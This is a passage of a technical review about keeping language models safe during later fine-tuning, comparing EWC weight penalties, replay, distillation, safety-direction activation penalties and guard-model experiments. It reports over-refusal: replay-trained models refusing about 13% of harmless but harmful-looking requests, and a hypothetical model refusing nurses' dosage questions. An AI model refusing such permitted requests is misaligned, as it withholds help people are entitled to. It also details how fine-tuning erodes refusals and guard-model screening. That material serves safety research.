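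Alssum and colleagues repeated the mathematics test on models from two other families, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. After ordinary fine-tuning, Mistral fulfilled 83.7% of harmful requests and Gemma fulfilled 78.8%. These rates were 7.1% and 4.0% for replay with stored outputs, and 12.5% and 11.1% for distillation. Distillation also lowered Mistral's mathematics score by 13 points, while replay lowered it by less than two. The researchers did not include EWC in these tests or in those with harmful data, so the evidence against it here comes from one model and one set of runs.

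### Why a finite penalty gives way

Suppose training on a new task pushes one weight with a constant gradient g. The EWC penalty pulls it back by λF times its distance from the anchor, so the two balance when

distance from anchor = g / (λF)

With g = 0.1, the weight settles 10 units from the anchor if λF is 0.01, and 0.01 units from it if λF is 10. It never stays exactly at the anchor, however strong the penalty.

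A weak penalty also takes a long time to have any effect. This table gives the distance moved with a learning rate of 0.01:

| Training steps | No penalty | λF = 0.01 | λF = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 |

After 1,000 steps, the weak penalty has made almost no difference.

Real gradients usually shrink as a model learns the new task, and the penalty then pulls the weight back towards its anchor. But the gradient can stay large if new data keep arriving or the new task conflicts with the safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes another possible source of pressure, a tendency of fine-tuned models to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Resetting the anchor after each round, as online EWC does, also allows small movements to add up. If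 a weight moves 0.01 in the same direction in each of 100 rounds, it ends up 1 unit from where safety training left it.

Low importance scores make the problem worse. Guo and colleagues calculated the empirical Fisher on 100 safety examples and found that safety training had reduced its largest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, as you might expect if importance scores approach zero when a model behaves confidently. If the scores of individual weights fall by as much, the same push will move a weight about 100 times further at the same λ. Fine-tuning then raised the curvature in part of the last layer, by a factor of 11 for safety but only 1.2 for science questions. A penalty calculated before fine-tuning would still use the old, low values.

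*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* also cites work on "safety basins", regions of weight space in which a model stays safe, with safety collapsing suddenly at the edge. A quadratic penalty rises smoothly, so it does not indicate where that edge is.

New training that is harmless at first can also affect safety later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain this through the curvature of the new task's loss. In a simple version, safety depends on one weight, s, but not on another, u. Both start at 0, and the new task has the loss −u − kus, where k is a small constant. At first the gradient for s is zero, so training moves only u. But after time t, u is about t, the gradient for s is about −kt, and s has moved about kt²/2. If the harm to safety is ½Fs², with F constant, it is about Fk²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time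 multiplies it by about 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a general form of this fourth-power growth for early training, assuming that the model starts out perfectly aligned and that nothing pulls it back. Their result is therefore a strong objection to methods that only choose a safe direction at the start, but a weaker one to EWC, whose penalty pulls the weights back. In the example, such a penalty would eventually hold s near kt/(λF), so the harm would still grow, but with the square of training time instead of the fourth power.

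### Weighting importance by safety cost

Ordinary importance scores protect unsafe behaviour along with safe behaviour. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in simulated robots that learn from rewards. They weighted each recorded action's contribution to the importance scores by 1/(1 + c), where c was the action's safety cost. An action with no safety cost counted fully and one with a cost of 9 counted a tenth as much, which left the weights that produce unsafe actions freer to change.

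Two of the robots, a "cheetah" and an "ant", earned rewards for running but had to stay below a speed limit. They lost or regained legs every million time steps. The third, a robot arm, had to do tasks such as closing a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The table gives average total safety costs from five runs, and the arm's success rate.

| Method | Cheetah: cost | Ant: cost | Arm: cost | Arm: success (%) |
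|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89 |
| EWC | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88 |
| EWC with cost-weighted importance | 6,294 | 11,209 | 126,259 | 79 |
| EWC with cost subtracted from reward | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14 |

Weighting importance by cost did not reliably make the robots safer. Its gains over EWC on the cheetah and the arm were much smaller than the variation in the results, and on the ant the cost rose slightly.

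The weighting was fairly mild for the running robots. Their cost was 1 for each step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise, so an unsafe step still counted half as much as a safe one. But the arm's cost was the mug's tilt in degrees, so an action with the mug on its side counted only 1/91 as much as one with the mug upright, and the result was hardly better. A more basic explanation is that the rewards did not change, and making an unsafe habit easier to unlearn does little good if training continues to reward it.

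Subtracting five times the safety cost from the reward, while still using EWC, cut that cost by more than 90% for the running robots and by about 80% for the arm, compared with EWC alone, although the arm then rarely completed its tasks. Coursey and colleagues did not test this change without EWC, so it is unclear how much EWC contributed. Three other methods that build safety limits into training, without EWC, also had low safety costs on both running robots. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from keeping safety in the training objective, as replay does for refusals in a language model.

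### Whether safety has its own weights

Protecting important weights would be most useful if safety depended on a small set of weights that mattered little to other abilities. A developer could then keep those weights nearly fixed and train the rest freely.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding such "safety regions". They ran each method on several models with different collections of safety examples, usually ten, and checked whether it picked out the same parts of the model each time. They measured overlap by dividing the number of parts the method picked out with every collection by the number it picked out with at least one. They could not reproduce the results of a method that looks for whole safety layers. For two methods that score individual weights or neurons, the overlap was between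 0.28 and 0.72, and it fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 when they removed the parts that also mattered for harmless requests. A method that works on LoRA's added matrices had lower overlap, below 0.1 after the same step.

Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no overlap, so scores like these suggest a common core. But the core is too small to rely on. A developer who calculated importance from one collection would protect many weights that would not be identified from another, and would miss others. Experiments on freezing supposed safety regions have also had mixed results. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing these regions preserved safety during fine-tuning and one in which it did not help against harmful data.

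Safety could also depend on particular directions in weight space rather than individual weights. Guo and colleagues found that one direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for safety, compared with 27% for science questions. Safety is therefore concentrated in a few directions, but those directions could also matter for other abilities.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, examined the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights of five models. Updates along these directions had unusually large effects, whether they made a model better at mathematics or more harmful. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and then removed these directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Any change along these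 directions seems to have a large effect.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) is more optimistic. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of features, and argues that the safety-relevant features in that list are readily separable. Both findings could be right, since features that are separate in the model's activity may still depend on shared weights. That would be a reason to protect the activity rather than the weights.

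Some methods still use Fisher information to guide weight updates. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) describe one, AlignGuard-LoRA, in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. It splits each update into two parts, strongly penalizing the part along the directions with the highest Fisher information and leaving the other freer to learn the new task. A further penalty discourages overlap between the two.

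On a Llama 3 model, the method reduced the decline in safety by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with little effect on the new tasks. Das and colleagues define the Fisher information using the loss on the task, so the directions it identifies may be important for everything the model does, like those that Ponkshe and colleagues found. The method could still help by limiting change where the model is most sensitive, but its success would not show that some weights serve only safety.

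### Penalising changes in internal activity

A penalty can act on what a network computes instead of on its weights. Distillation applies such a penalty to all of a layer's activity. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restrict the penalty to one direction in each of several layers.

To find the direction, they gave a model 520 harmful requests, pairing each one with a refusal and then with a compliant answer, and averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning problems and penalised the squared movement along this direction. Training needed no safety examples beyond those used to find the direction.

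| Model and test | Before fine-tuning (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights: harmful requests fulfilled | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 |
| 3 billion weights: science questions correct | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| 7 billion weights: harmful requests fulfilled | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| 7 billion weights: science questions correct | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |

The penalty removed the increase in harmful answers in both models. Accuracy on the science questions was a few points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but with 448 questions, chance could explain the difference in either model. Results on mathematics competitions were mixed.

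Training can still make a model unsafe through layers that a penalty doesn't cover. In the smaller model, Zhu and colleagues first penalised seven layers, and the activity there hardly moved along the safety direction. But the model remained just as unsafe, because activity in later layers shifted as much as before. The penalty worked only when they extended it to 14 layers. In the larger model, extending it too far made safety worse, so penalising every layer is not a safe default.

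Fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, or models from two other families, did not produce the same pattern of worse safety with reasoning intact. The penalty has therefore worked in only two closely related models.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, combine the idea with importance weighting in guard models, which screen requests before another model receives them. For each guard model, they found 32 directions that help separate harmful from harmless requests, and penalised movement along each direction according to an importance score. The score is the average squared activity along the direction, calculated without gradients. They call it an approximation to the Fisher information, but it measures how active a direction is, which may differ from how much the output depends on it.

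Fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless examples lowered the refusal rate of one guard model, Granite Guardian, from 85% to 0%, and the penalty brought it back to 75%. The test used only 20 harmful prompts, so these rates represent 17, 0 and 15 refusals. The researchers counted refusals by searching for keywords, which works poorly for guard models. By this measure, another guard model, LlamaGuard, refused only 5% of harmful prompts before any fine-tuning.

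A larger test on a third guard model, WildGuard, is more convincing. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.2% to 17.1%, and the penalty lowered it to 3.6%. The method checks the model's activity on safety prompts throughout training, so it benefits from old examples much as replay does.

The same experiments show that a model can become less safe even when its activity moves little. After ordinary fine-tuning, WildGuard's activity moved much less than that of the other two models, yet its refusals fell from 35% to 5%. With the penalty, Granite Guardian's activity moved nearly twice as far, but it kept most of its refusals. Keeping harmful and harmless requests distinguishable seems to matter more than limiting how far the activity moves. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restraining either weights or activity alone is not enough,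 and proposes restraining both.

### Refusals and behaviour in new situations

Most of these tests count only refusals, which are just one sign of the values developers try to train. A model could become less honest about its mistakes, or more careless with a user's files, without any change in its score. Das and colleagues call refusal and toxicity scores behavioural proxies, and warn that a model can score well on them while remaining misaligned.

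Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests without erasing everything that produced the refusals. Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity. After fine-tuning, the classifiers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones 98% of the time, but they could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. Guo and colleagues found that the internal signal for refusal survived fine-tuning but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it. Training on a few safety examples was enough to restore refusals. Brief retraining after each round of fine-tuning may therefore be a practical alternative to protecting weights during it, at least for behaviour that developers know to test.

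Importance scores have a similar limitation. If a weight matters for honesty in long conversations but does not affect short refusals, its importance calculated from those refusals will be zero, and the penalty will not protect it.

Some evidence suggests that protection extends beyond the examples used. Alssum and colleagues replayed safety examples from one collection and tested the model on three others, where it still refused almost every request. But those collections, like the first, consisted of direct requests for harmful help. In Hossain and colleagues' results for WildGuard, the penalty made the model worse at refusing requests involving physical harm. The model fulfilled none of these requests before or after ordinary fine-tuning, but 10% of them after fine-tuning with the penalty. The researchers attribute this to a lack of such requests among the 38 different harmful prompts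 they used to guide the penalty. The result could also be due to chance, since the category seems to have had very few test prompts.

### Preserving flaws

An importance penalty protects whatever the model had learned, including its mistakes. Suppose safety training has taught a model to refuse when nurses ask for the maximum dose of a common drug. If the refusals used to calculate importance depend on the same weights as this one, the penalty will make this one harder to correct. With λF = 10, holding a weight 1 unit from its anchor takes a sustained gradient of 10, a hundred times the gradient in the earlier example. Strengthening the protection against harmful fine-tuning therefore also makes it harder for the developer to fix the model.

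In *Act on What You See* (2026), a robot first learns to move politely among people, then learns to slow down or stop before a collision, while EWC protects the polite behaviour. If the robot had also learned to cut too close in front of people in the first stage, the EWC penalty would make that habit harder to remove in the second.

Replay can also preserve flaws. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with harmful data, models trained with stored outputs refused about 13% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 2% for distillation and 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the extra safety data made the models oversensitive. They do not report the refusal rate immediately after safety training, so replay may have preserved an existing fault or made it worse.

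Stored examples are at least easier to correct than importance scores. A developer who finds a bad refusal among 250 examples can delete it or write a better answer, and recalculate the stored outputs. No entry in a list of seven billion importance scores corresponds to that refusal, and lowering the scores of the weights that produce it would also weaken the protection of every good refusal that depends on those weights.
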